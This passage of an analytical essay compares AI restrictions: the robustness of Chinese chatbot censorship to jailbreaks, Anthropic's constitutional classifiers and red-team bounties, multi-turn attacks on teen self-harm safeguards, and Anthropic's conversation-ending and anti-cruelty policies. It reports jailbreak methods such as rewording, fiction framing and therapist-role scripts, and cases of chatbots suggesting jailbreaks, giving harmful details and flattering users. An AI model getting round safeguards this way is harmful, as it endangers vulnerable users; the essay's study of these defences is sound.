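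Robustness also depended heavily on language. Claude's refusals failed almost four times as often in Chinese as in English, while DeepSeek had the worst result in English but one of the best in French. The gap between the Chinese and American groups was 34 percentage points in English and 14 in Chinese. A company that tests its safeguards only in English could badly misjudge how well they work in other languages.

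Gemini's good result warrants some caution because the measure covers only requests that a model initially refused. A model that refuses only the most blatant requests may look robust because those refusals are the easiest to maintain. On a different set of 58 harmful political requests, Gemini refused 20.7%, far less than any other model in the main comparison, while Claude refused 87.9%. Claude is therefore the more reliable example of a model with both properties.

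The most important limitation is that the 74.5% figure is only indirect evidence about state censorship. The requests asked for help with authoritarian acts, such as manipulating elections, staging a military coup or persecuting an ethnic group, and not for information about what happened at Tiananmen. American models also refuse many requests for help with such acts, so a good part of what the attacks overcame was probably ordinary safety training. A Chinese company may have worked much harder on the subjects its regulator checks, or it may have relied on the same kind of training for both kinds of request.

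Liu and colleagues also call these results preliminary. They treat the rates as a lower bound on what an attacker with unlimited attempts could achieve, and warn against reading them as estimates of what real users would get. Few people would reword a request 64 times, and even fewer would do it as systematically as a program built for the purpose.

### The forbidden topics themselves

On topics that China censors, Naseh and colleagues got a privately run copy of DeepSeek's R1 to answer about 98% of the 10,030 questions it had censored. That is strong evidence about one model from early 2025, running without the company's filters.

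In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) measured how much censored models know about these topics. They wrote 90 questions on 12 subjects, including Falun Gong, Xinjiang and the Tiananmen protests. They used an uncensored American model to compile more than 1,500 facts that a good answer might mention, and had a second model check them. Then they asked two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models each question ten times and counted how many of these facts the answers included.

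The smaller Qwen3 model produced 26% of the facts under normal use and 73% after further training on material unrelated to the censored subjects. That training included none of the missing facts, so they must already have been in the model.

The models could also recognise many of their own falsehoods. When the researchers presented a model's answers as another model's work and asked whether they were accurate, the censored models judged them nearly as well as the uncensored one did. This fits Frank's finding that recognition doesn't make a model censor.

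The result also held for much larger models, including a later version of R1, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5. Under normal use, all three scored below 30 out of 100 for honesty on these questions. The researchers raised the scores considerably without changing the models' weights. But none of their methods removed every falsehood, so a user who gets past the censorship may still get a mix of fact and propaganda, with no easy way to tell them apart.

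Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully to ones they always refused, so these figures don't describe the strictest part of the censorship. They expected an existing method to remove most of the consistent refusals, but they did not test this.

The censorship also varies by developer. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* reports in its online summary that the Chinese model families Kimi, GLM and MiMo gave fairly honest answers to begin with, although Kimi showed some signs of censorship. Yet Kimi refused 84.7% of the requests about China in Liu and colleagues' experiment on civic activity. The two studies may have used different versions of Kimi. Kimi may also be more willing to state a sensitive fact than to help someone act on a grievance, which would fit the old pattern of Chinese social media censorship.

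Most of the available figures for the most recent models come from plain requests, without rewording or jailbreaks. In *InfoOps Bench*, published in July 2026, DeepSeek V4 Flash helped with 96% of harmless political claims but only 18% of claims critical of China. Moonshot's service blocked 55 of 200 China-critical prompts before its Kimi K3 model could answer. Neither figure measures robustness, but the second shows that a jailbreak on a company's own service has to get past any filter as well as the model.

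### What happens when an ordinary user rephrases

For *Controlling information in the age of AI*, the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders tested DeepSeek, Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen with more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics. Questions in English, French and Japanese drew almost the same refusals and official statements as questions in Mandarin.

Reporters Without Borders got nearly identical replies however it worded its questions about human rights or China's political system. When asked about a July 2025 food scandal in which hundreds of children suffered lead poisoning, DeepSeek gave a vague answer about the government's priorities, and it was just as vague when asked who was responsible. The group campaigns against Chinese censorship and gives examples rather than success rates, but it tested the services that people use, with their filters in place.

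*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models in Chinese and English on Taiwan's status, and all six Chinese models failed in both languages. Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 scored 0 out of 10 in each. The highest scorer of the six, MiniMax M2, got 5 in Chinese and 6 in English.

Naseh and colleagues found a larger effect of language when they translated their 10,030 questions. R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. The researchers had selected questions that R1 censored in English, so some drop in other languages was inevitable. But selection can't easily explain why R1 censored so many fewer questions in Farsi than in Chinese. Perhaps DeepSeek put less effort into languages that matter less to its regulator. Reporters Without Borders tested neither Korean nor Farsi, so the two findings don't really conflict.

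In English, R1's censorship held up well against ordinary changes in wording. Naseh and colleagues had another model write 30 new questions for each of 96 sensitive categories, and R1 censored all 30 questions in 66 of the categories. The lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous economic campaign of the late 1950s.

A clumsy jailbreak attempt can even backfire. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on politically sensitive prompts and found that one kind of manipulation led to more refusals. The models are now old, so this result favours the censors only slightly. It does show that jailbreaks vary greatly in quality, and that someone who improvises one shouldn't expect the success rates of a research program.

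The same restriction can seem effective to a journalist who asks sensible questions and weak to a computer scientist who tries to get around it, and both may be right about the users they have in mind.

### How much still holds against a determined user

A simple formula combines strictness and robustness. Suppose a model refuses a share *r* of forbidden requests, and that attacks can overcome a share *a* of those refusals. The share that still holds against a determined user is

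*r*(1 − *a*).

A hypothetical model refuses 80% of forbidden requests (*r* = 0.80) and loses 74.5% of those refusals to attacks (*a* = 0.745), the Chinese models' average in English. Under attack, it still refuses 0.80 × 0.255, or about 20%, of the requests. A second hypothetical model that refuses only 40% of the requests but loses 10% of its refusals to attacks still refuses 0.40 × 0.90, or 36%.

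The first model refuses twice as many plain requests as the second, but it stops only slightly more than half as many when users are determined. A regulator who checked only plain refusals would pick the wrong model for stopping determined users. The share of requests that stay blocked can also never exceed *r*, because even perfect robustness doesn't block requests that a model answers the first time.

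### A restriction built to withstand attack

Chinese developers may not have tried very hard to make their censorship robust. The regulator's published pass marks are based on refusals of prepared test questions, so a company can meet them without stopping a persistent attacker. A restriction designed to resist attack would better show what is possible.

Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, has built a service-level filter to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filter, called "constitutional classifiers," is far more capable than a list of banned words. The original version used two language models, one to check the user's message and the other to check the reply as Claude wrote it. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from a written list of what to allow, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and what to block,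 such as purifying restricted chemicals.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a method that works on most questions in a field. The researchers chose this goal because someone without expertise would need reliable answers to many questions to make a weapon. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got all ten test questions answered in even half the detail an unrestricted model would give, though some participants did extract harmful information.

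The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so the researchers trained a more selective version for chemical weapons. In automated tests, it refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. The 3,000 hours of attacks tested the prototype, while the 0.38-point increase was measured on the later version, so the results don't show that a single system was both that robust and that selective.

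According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, someone found a universal jailbreak for the first generation of classifiers during a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to find flaws.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. A check that uses very little compute reads the model's internal activations during every conversation and passes suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a more thorough classifier. That classifier reads the reply together with the question because some replies look harmless on their own.

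| | 2025 classifiers | 2026 successor |
|---|---|---|
| Result against attacks | Refused over 95% of attempts in automated tests | One serious vulnerability in about 198,000 human attempts |
| Effect on real traffic | 0.38 points more refusals | 0.05% of queries flagged |
| Computing cost | 23.7% added to the model's cost | 3.5% of the earlier generation's overhead |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the classifier system and found one serious vulnerability, which took a tester 30 hours to find, but no universal jailbreak. An attack counted as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The classifiers also ran in the background on real Claude queries for a month. At the rate measured there, the system would refuse 5,000 out of every 10 million queries.

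Finding only one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts doesn't establish that the successor is more robust than what it replaced. Cunningham and colleagues found 13 in about 695,000 attempts on a system of the older design. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 3.7 on average, but would yield one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The large reductions in refusals and computing are much better established.

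There are other reasons for caution. All the researchers work for Anthropic. Expert attackers outside the bounty program also found universal jailbreaks against an intermediate version, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. And the success rates can't be compared directly with those of Liu and colleagues, who counted an attack as successful if it got one refused request answered. Anthropic's testers had the harder task of finding a method that worked on most of the questions.

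### Whether this is the better existence proof

Even with those reservations, the classifiers are better evidence than Chinese censorship that a restriction can be both narrow and robust. Anthropic designed them to be both and measured both properties on the same 2026 system. They also partly rebut the trade groups' argument that some users will always escape a restriction. Some will, but escaping is much harder when it takes 30 hours of skilled work than when it takes a few rewordings.

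However, the classifiers show only that companies can restrict some kinds of content, not whatever they like. Anthropic could write down fairly exactly what it wanted to block, and dangerous instructions are usually visible in the conversation, even if only when the classifier reads the question and answer together. This doesn't establish whether a chatbot's harm to a distressed person is equally visible.

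The 0.05% figure is also of little use for judging the effect on people who ask about subjects close to the restricted one, such as chemistry students, because their questions are a small part of all traffic. Cunningham and colleagues mention that the low-compute check, tested on its own, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, but they don't give a rate.

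And like any service-level filter, the classifiers would be no help with a downloaded model.

China is better evidence than Anthropic's classifiers that a legal requirement can get a whole industry to install restrictions. Anthropic built its classifiers under its own safety policy, with a large research staff. A small company facing a new law might only manage restrictions that are much easier to bypass.

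### Whom a leaky restriction still stops

A leaky restriction can still do most of what a censor wants through friction, the deterrent effect that Margaret Roberts described in a 2018 book on the Chinese internet. The two models in the earlier example show when friction is enough. Suppose a share *d* of the people making forbidden requests are determined and the rest give up after one refusal. The share of requests that a restriction stops is then

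*r*(1 − *da*).

If nobody is determined, the strict but fragile model stops 80% of requests and the lenient but robust one stops 40%. The fragile model stops more requests until about 72% of the people asking are determined. In most populations the share is surely much lower, so a censor who wants to stop as many requests as possible would choose the fragile model.

The censorship mainly stops people with a passing interest, who won't spend an evening on a question about 1989. It also stops people who don't realise that anything is missing. Reporters Without Borders asked DeepSeek twice why the journalist Zhang Zhan was in prison, and got nearly the same reply each time. DeepSeek praised China's judiciary as independent and never mentioned Zhang by name. A reader who knew nothing about the case might accept that as the answer and stop asking.

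The restriction does little against a researcher with a downloaded copy or an activist who already knows what the model leaves out. They can share what they learn, but in China they still have to get it past social media censors. A government can tolerate a few well-informed people if it mainly fears collective action.

Friction is much less useful when one success can do great damage. A weapons restriction that deters 99 curious people but not one competent terrorist fails at its main purpose, which is why Anthropic paid people to spend days attacking its system. Even so, getting past a safeguard can leave the attacker with a model that is noticeably worse at science. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks of the kind that could evade the older classifiers, and the model's score on a difficult science test fell from 74% to 49% under one and 32% under the other.

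The protective value of friction depends on how persistent the people at risk are. A single refusal may stop someone who asks about suicide methods on impulse. But OpenAI says Adam Raine repeatedly got past its safety mechanisms, so a safeguard that works only on the first attempt would miss some of the people who most need it.

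## Whether protecting a person in distress is like blocking a topic

Suppose two people use the same chatbot. One asks, "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" The other is a fifteen-year-old who started using it for homework. Over six weeks, the teenager mentions sleeping badly, then quitting the football team, then feeling that everyone at home would be happier with one fewer person to worry about. One evening, the teenager asks for help writing a letter to a younger brother.

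A Chinese company has to keep its chatbot from answering questions about Tiananmen. A protective rule would require a chatbot to notice when a teenager is in distress and respond well. Developers would use post-training and filters for both tasks, but protecting the teenager is harder in most respects.

### The banned question and the teenager

The Tiananmen question contains the name of its subject, so even a crude word list catches it. People invent substitutes such as "May 35th", but those are names too, so a company can add them to the list.

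The teenager never uses a word that would be on a blocklist, and models handle hints much worse than plain statements. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) cites a study in which DeepSeek's R1 responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit statements of suicidal thinking but only 51.9% of implicit ones. R1 also censored Chinese political questions fairly consistently, however people phrased them in English, so a model that censors well can still be bad at recognising distress.

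Newer models seem better at picking up hints. In the same paper's 15-turn simulations, users hinted at suicide in ways that only someone familiar with their culture would recognise. GPT-4o referred to the risk in 8.3% of its responses and GPT-5 in 41.7%.

A filter can also judge the Tiananmen question from a single message. A request for a letter to a younger brother looks ordinary unless the system also reads the user's messages from the previous six weeks, some of which may be in other chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes this problem, in which each conversation looks harmless on its own. A check that sees one message at a time will miss such a case, however good the check is. To catch it, the company has to keep notes on the user's state of mind, which intrudes on privacy in a way that a word list doesn't.

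Even a company that kept everything would often be wrong about who is in danger. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, based on a March 2026 workshop with AI companies, clinicians and people with lived experience, says that any assessment is poor at predicting actual suicide and self-harm.

Once a chatbot has recognised that a person is in distress, it must say something helpful, which is much harder to specify and grade than withholding an answer. When DeepSeek deletes an answer about Tiananmen and writes "Let's talk about something else", it does all that censorship requires, but the same reply to the teenager would be a serious failure.

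But false alarms can do less harm in the protective case. A person whose harmless political question is refused gets no help, whereas a chatbot that wrongly suspects despair can still help with the letter and ask how the teenager has been feeling. This matters because the signs are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about one message in 2,000 contains an explicit or implicit sign of suicidal thinking, and concedes that its detection system must accept some false alarms to catch a useful share. A developer can tolerate far more false alarms if the response is a kind question than if it is a locked account.

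The two users also want different things. The person asking about Tiananmen wants the answer that the restriction blocks, while the teenager may want to be noticed. For the teenager, a safeguard that only causes delay may save a life. In Psychiatric Times' *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (2025), the clinical psychologist Ursula Whiteside says that people in a suicidal crisis mostly want relief from pain, and are unlikely to feel as strongly in a few days or even hours. She counts making a person's preferred method harder to reach among the most effective forms of prevention.

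Some people in distress do resist the safeguards. Whiteside describes scripts that suicidal users share online, which instruct a chatbot to act as a therapist and never refer the user to professionals. A lonely user who has grown attached to a flattering chatbot may resist simply by asking it to act the way it did before.

### Where the safeguards worked

Alex Colville's test for the China Media Project is the most direct evidence on how Chinese chatbots treat a user in distress. Colville asked DeepSeek, Doubao and Baidu's Ernie 4.5 eleven questions in Chinese and English, using their public websites or apps. The questions began innocently, became steadily more worrying, and included the jailbreak tactic that ChatGPT had suggested to Adam Raine, according to his family's lawsuit.

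As soon as the questions turned dark, all three chatbots urged Colville to talk to a professional or a trusted person and listed crisis lines. None of them validated the suicidal thoughts. Colville found failures only in English, where a jailbreak that had failed in Chinese got DeepSeek and Ernie to give detailed information that could have helped someone harm themselves. Both quickly added warnings to seek help. Colville suggests that the English versions may be less regulated.

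The test was one person asking eleven questions. Colville didn't put the same questions to ChatGPT, so the comparison is between a short test and a lawsuit's account of several months. Questions that grow steadily more alarming are also easier to recognise as a crisis than the teenager's scattered remarks. The test shows that these chatbots had working safeguards, at least in Chinese, for a crisis expressed fairly openly.

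OpenAI has published much more data, though it evaluated its own product. In October 2025, it tested an updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI scored 91% of the responses as acceptable, up from 77% for the version it had released in August. Clinicians who compared the update with GPT-4o, the model Raine had used, found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the update. The improvement came within two months of the Raines' lawsuit. That timing fits the argument that companies had lacked an incentive, although OpenAI was already describing such work in August.

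OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on the Sol and Luna versions of that model, gives a self-harm score of 93.4% on a set of hard prompts as of August 2026. On a separate test of how it treats users under 18, Sol scored 98.7% for self-harm. In long simulated conversations with a user who kept pushing, 90.1% of Sol's messages were acceptable, down from 96.7% for the model it replaced. OpenAI says it saw no such decline when it tried the new model with real users, and that it would investigate the difference.

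OpenAI chose these tests because its models were failing them, and it ran them without the filters used in ChatGPT, so failures in ordinary use should be much rarer. But the 90.1% is the share of individual replies that followed the rules. If each reply had an independent 9.9% chance of breaking them, a conversation with ten replies would contain at least one bad reply about 65% of the time. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower that figure, but one bad reply may be enough to harm a person in crisis.

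OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With the 900 million weekly users the company reported in February 2026, that rate would mean about 1.35 million people a week.

### What long conversations do

OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer it was trained not to give. OpenAI also admitted that its filter had let through some content it should have blocked, usually because the filter rated the content as less serious than it was.

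A long conversation gives the model more evidence and more chances to make mistakes. In one study cited in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, models became more likely to acknowledge the risk after a user had disclosed it several times, but 14% of responses still encouraged the user to keep chatting. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), however, cites research suggesting that models get worse at detecting suicidal thinking as a conversation gets deeper. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the model and on how the user talks.

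*SAFE-Teen* is designed to separate some of these things. It keeps a scenario fixed and varies how openly a simulated teenager discloses distress, reacts to a refusal, and takes suggestions such as talking to an adult. A chatbot that does well with a frank and cooperative teenager may do badly with one who says "never mind" and changes the subject.

OpenAI's main remedy so far is safety summaries, short notes that a separate model writes about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT uses them for a limited time, and only when a serious concern arises. In May 2026 OpenAI reported that its updates had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% when the signs were spread over several conversations. It gave no starting rates, so the 50% could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies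 written with the notes and those written without them, which suggests the restriction is reasonably narrow. The company still calls the problem "a difficult, long-term challenge".

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, a more recent model, improved significantly on conversations in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent. The model also refused fewer harmless requests than its predecessors. A protective restriction needs both improvements, though again OpenAI measured them itself.

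The evidence from Chinese censorship can't fill this gap because neither Liu and colleagues nor Ablove and colleagues tested long conversations. A censor rarely needs a restriction to last through months of conversation with someone the chatbot remembers.

### One attack, four companies

In May and June 2026, researchers at McGill University ran the same attacks on four companies' chatbots (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, *Online Harms AI Audit*, 2026). The attacks covered six kinds of harm taken from a Canadian bill, including inducing children to harm themselves, bullying children, and terrorism. A separate AI model played the attacker, starting with a harmless topic and working towards a harmful request over up to 20 turns, in English or French. Another model judged the replies, and an attack counted as successful only if a reply was both convincing and specific.

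The researchers tested most of the products twice. They used the API, which has few added safeguards, and then the consumer app.

| Product | Attacks that succeeded through the API | Attacks that succeeded in the consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 2% | 10% in English, 3% in French |
| Meta AI | No API available | 5% |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 62% | 38% |
| Gemini (Google) | 62% | 67% |

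ChatGPT's app did much better than its API, perhaps largely because of OpenAI's added safeguards. But the app mostly ran a smaller model than the one the researchers tested through the API, so they couldn't tell which difference mattered. Meta AI shows the effect of an added layer more clearly. Its filter blocked 87% of the conversations outright, though without an API the researchers couldn't test the model alone. Gemini's app added essentially no protection.

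These rates cover all six harms. On self-harm alone, Claude refused every version of the request, and none of the 12 attempts on Meta AI's app succeeded. For the version of Gemini in the table, 4 of 12 attempts through the API succeeded, compared with 10 of 12 for the version before it. Google greatly improved this safeguard in one release, but in the same release successful attacks on the bullying safeguard rose from one in six to six in six. The exact rates mean little with so few attempts, but a company evidently can't assume that a safeguard that passed its tests in one release will still work in the next.

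Gemini failed 62% of the time, while another company's model failed 2% of the time under the same attacks, so the technology allows a much lower failure rate than Gemini's. Steel and colleagues call the gap "a fixable design choice, not a technical limit". The 2% comes from one successful attack in 60 attempts, and the true rate could be as high as about 9%, which is still far below Gemini's. Google also seems able to train firm refusals, since Gemini's held up well on the political requests that Liu and colleagues tested.

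The spread doesn't disprove other claims of impossibility. Even Claude's model failed once, so a company is right to say it can't promise zero failures. The audit also didn't count refusals of harmless requests. A chatbot that refused everything would have scored 0%, so the 2% alone doesn't show that anyone has built a restriction that is both narrow and robust.

The attacker was also nothing like the teenager. It imitated a determined user who knows some tricks, so the audit measured how well chatbots resist manipulation and provides less evidence about whether they notice despair.

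As a simple sign of whether a chatbot had noticed a risk, the researchers recorded whether it mentioned a crisis line or similar help during the attacks about self-harm. Claude's app did so in 11 of 12 conversations, ChatGPT's in 6 and Gemini's in 5. When help appeared, it usually came by the second turn, and in 86% of those conversations it came by the fourth. A teenager whose despair emerges in the sixth week might never be shown a crisis line. Mentioning one also doesn't guarantee safety, because in 3 of the 49 conversations that included one, the chatbot still ended up producing the harmful content.

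### Refusing the subject

Meta AI had a low failure rate, but its filter mostly stopped conversations at the harmless opening message and often locked the account for 24 hours. It blocked 10 of the 12 conversations about self-harm. One of the two self-harm attacks opened with coping with school pressure, and the other with nutrition and body image. The audit counts the blocked conversations as successes, but a real teenager might well begin by asking how to cope with school.

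The clinical objection to blunt refusal is that it can turn away someone who has just found the courage to speak. Whiteside says that many people hide suicidal thoughts because they fear judgement, different treatment or losing control of their choices, and that they get through by connecting with other people. A refusal followed by a locked account could easily feel like the judgement they feared. Whiteside wants chatbots to act as "bridges", keeping the person company for the moment and leading them to human help.

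This is a good objection to blocking the subject, but a protective restriction can target encouragement and instructions and leave the rest of the conversation open. Whiteside draws a similar line, saying that chatbots must block information about methods "every time" and need "hard stops" on encouraging harm or romanticising suicide. Under such a rule, the teenager could still talk about despair at length. The chatbot would refuse only to help with an attempt or to agree that the family would be better off without them.

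The Raines say in their complaint that OpenAI replaced outright refusal with staying in the conversation. Whiteside's line suggests that the company could have done both.

The line establishes what the chatbot must not say, but experts are less sure what it should say. The technology newsletter Platformer notes that suggesting a crisis hotline or a break seems better than nothing but is easy to ignore. Partnership on AI says that some users don't want to be handed over to a human, and that it is hard to validate someone's feelings without becoming sycophantic. It also warns that some legal mandates may lack supporting evidence.

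Clinicians whom OpenAI asked to judge whether responses were desirable agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Two people who each approved half the responses at random would agree 50% of the time, so that is not very impressive for a yes-or-no judgement. But the question was broad and the conversations were difficult. Clinicians would probably agree far more often on whether a reply had described a method, which is the part of the task most like censorship.

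### Topics and ways of relating

Some of the harms that protective rules cover can be blocked much like a banned topic. Details of a suicide method are dangerous in almost any reply to a user at risk, and a filter can detect them without using the start of the conversation. Removing them does no harm as long as the chatbot keeps talking to the user. Sexual content in chats with minors is similar once the service knows or suspects that the user is a minor, since a classifier can recognise a sexual reply and nobody needs the chatbot to provide one.

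The censorship evidence applies well to these cases. Chinese companies have shown that several layers of checks can stop most replies of a recognisable kind. The weaknesses also apply, including jailbreaks. In two of six attempts, Gemini's app gave dangerous details about an overdose because the attacker asked for them as part of a fictional case file.

Flattery and dependence are different because no particular sentence is forbidden. Telling a teenager "I'm glad you told me" once is kind, but if the teenager hears it from a model every night instead of spending time with a friend, it may help keep them from having friends. The harm comes from how the model interacts with the user, so it can occur in a conversation about homework as easily as in one about death.

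OpenAI's scores for the two kinds of harm have followed different patterns. The GPT-5 figures come from an October 2025 OpenAI report, and the figures for its successors come from the company's December report. "Mental health" here covers replies to users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, where the usual danger is that the chatbot plays along.

| Acceptable responses on hard tests | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5, October 2025 | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
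|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | 90.6% | 95.9% | 93.5% | 97.0% |
| Self-harm (for GPT-5, statements of intent) | 87.4% | 93.3% | 93.7% | 96.3% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% | 78.5% | 95.5% |
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% | 68.4% | 91.5% |

OpenAI warns against comparing scores from different reports, so the safest comparisons are between the two GPT-5 versions and between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. In both pairs, scores for topic-like harms started above 87% and rose by a few points, while scores for relational harms started much lower and rose by at least 17 points. The most likely reason is that OpenAI had been training against self-harm content since 2023 and began addressing emotional reliance much later.

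The jump from 50.7% to 97.6% in about seven weeks is good evidence that a developer can train the manner in which a model responds, and this evidence doesn't depend on the Chinese case. However, the scores measure only the model's replies. A grader can tell whether a reply discourages the user from seeing friends, but not whether the user has stopped seeing them, so a model could score 97.6% while some of its users grow steadily more dependent on it.

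Censorship is only a weak parallel for limiting flattery. Chinese developers do train a manner into their models when they teach them to recite the official line, but that manner is tied to a set of subjects, although CEIAS found that it leaked into answers about Estonia. A limit on flattery would have to apply to every subject from the start. Such a limit probably isn't a targeted restriction, since it changes the tone of nearly every reply. For a companion app, the tone may be most of what the customer is paying for. The psychiatrist Allen Frances, who interviewed Whiteside, argues that a safer ChatGPT would be less sycophantic and therefore less attractive and much less profitable. If he is right, weak incentives explain more of the failure to limit flattery than of the failure to block method details, but a company that limited flattery would also give up more of its product.

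Eating disorders fall between the two cases. Instructions for starving oneself resemble a topic, while ordinary diet tips harm only certain people. In OpenAI's August 2026 tests of how GPT-5.6 Sol treats under-18s, eating disorders scored lowest of the six categories, at 80.8%, up from 63.5% for the previous model. Some of the remaining failures may come from users never mentioning the disorder, a problem the industry coalition raised.

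The teenager's letter is harder still. It mentions no suicide method and contains nothing else a filter would flag. Helping with it is kind if the brother is leaving for university, but may be disastrous if it is a suicide note. The chatbot can tell which it is only by connecting remarks from six weeks of conversation, or by asking.

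## Restrictions meant to protect the AI system itself

At least one developer, Anthropic, also restricts what users may do to its chatbot, in case the chatbot can be harmed. Nobody knows whether an AI model is a *moral patient*, the philosophical term for anything whose interests count morally, as a dog's interest in not being kicked does.

Anthropic says it is "highly uncertain" whether Claude has moral status, now or in the future, and in the meantime it looks for precautions with little downside. If the models have interests, the precautions have prevented some harm, and if they don't, the company has lost very little.

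### How Claude ends a conversation

The first of these precautions dates from August 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) announced that the models could end a chat in the company's consumer apps when a user was persistently abusive or kept asking for something harmful.

Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic examined what the model reported about its preferences and how it behaved. The model avoided harmful tasks, such as producing sexual content involving minors or helping with terrorism. It showed what the company calls "apparent distress" when real users pressed for such content, and in simulations it tended to end such conversations when it could.

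The model avoids these requests, but this is weak evidence that it has any welfare. Post-training teaches a model to refuse them, so it would probably avoid them whether or not it feels anything. Anthropic doesn't claim otherwise, and describes the feature as part of "exploratory work".

Claude must first refuse and then try to steer the conversation somewhere more productive. It may close the chat only if several attempts have failed and there seems to be no hope of a useful exchange, or if the user asks it to.

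Once the chat is closed, the user can't send any more messages in it. But they can open a new chat immediately, and their other chats still work. They can also edit an earlier message in the closed chat and continue from there, which Anthropic allows so that nobody loses a long piece of work.

Anthropic also tells Claude not to end a chat when the user may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else. Some people in a crisis are abusive, and ending the chat could do serious harm, so protecting the user takes priority over protecting the model.

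The exception works only if Claude notices the risk. A furious user who is suicidal but never says so looks much like any other furious user, which is the same problem as with the teenager's letter. The model's ability to recognise distress therefore limits how safe a restriction that protects the model can be for users.

### The ban on cruelty

As a second measure, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now forbids users to "engage in sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". The rule is the last item in a list that also covers promoting suicide, encouraging eating disorders and bullying people. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October, announced changes "to address abusive behavior toward our models" that took effect on 12 November.

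The list doesn't define "needless" or "cruel", but Anthropic explained the ban's scope in a statement quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026). It applies to "extreme cases" in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". It doesn't cover ordinary frustration, pushback, dark creative themes or model testing.

Closing the chat will remain the main response to such behaviour, according to a reply on X reported in Sood's *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) specifies that this applies on Claude.ai and in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Sood points out that the new wording doesn't mention bans, but a ban is possible because the policy's general terms let Anthropic warn, limit, suspend or cut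 off a user who breaks any of its rules.

The policy also covers businesses that build products on Claude, and their customers. If chats can't be closed in those products, Anthropic would have to rely on warnings and account limits, or on the business.

### The same tools with a harder target

These measures use much the same methods as Chinese censorship. Claude's feature ends the conversation, as some Chinese filters do, but the model decides when to do this and the app then locks the chat. A developer could instead use a separate filter that reads the user's messages and locks the chat without involving the model.

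Anthropic evidently cares what people use these tools for. The policy that protects Claude from cruelty also forbids customers from using Claude to "identify specific content to censor on behalf of a government organization".

The main technical problem is again precision, but the target is harder to define than a banned topic. A word filter would treat the sentence "You are worthless and I'm going to delete you" the same way whether it came from someone tormenting a chatbot for fun, a novelist whose villain is threatening a robot, a programmer who has just lost an afternoon's work, or a researcher testing how Claude reacts to threats.

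Telling them apart requires some idea of what the user is trying to do, and users can lie about that. Someone who wants to be cruel can claim to be writing a novel. This is a standard jailbreak, and it's likely to work well against a rule that exempts fiction. The phrase "no discernible purpose" also favours the user, because any plausible purpose takes the conversation outside the ban.

In another respect, the task is easier than protecting a teenager, because abuse is normally visible in the messages, and "sustained" abuse gives the model many messages to judge from.

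Waiting for several failed attempts at redirection also makes over-refusal less likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that Claude must judge a conversation abusive three times before it closes the chat. It wrongly does so 5% of the time for a harmless conversation and rightly does so 90% of the time for an abusive one. If the three judgements were independent, Claude would close

0.05³ = 0.0125%

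of harmless conversations, or one in 8,000, and

0.9³ = 72.9%

of abusive ones. The real gain would be smaller, because whatever misled Claude the first time, such as a gruesome story, would probably mislead it again. But the direction is right. A developer can make this restriction very precise if it's willing to let a good deal of abuse continue.

Anthropic seems willing to restrict users to protect Claude, but an abusive user can get around the restriction by opening another chat, a loophole no censor would accept. The design makes some sense if the aim is to shorten each abusive conversation. It makes much less sense if the aim is to stop a person from being cruel to Claude at all, because a user who opens ten chats can be abusive in every one until Claude closes it. The account sanctions in the new policy at least give Anthropic a way to deal with such a person.

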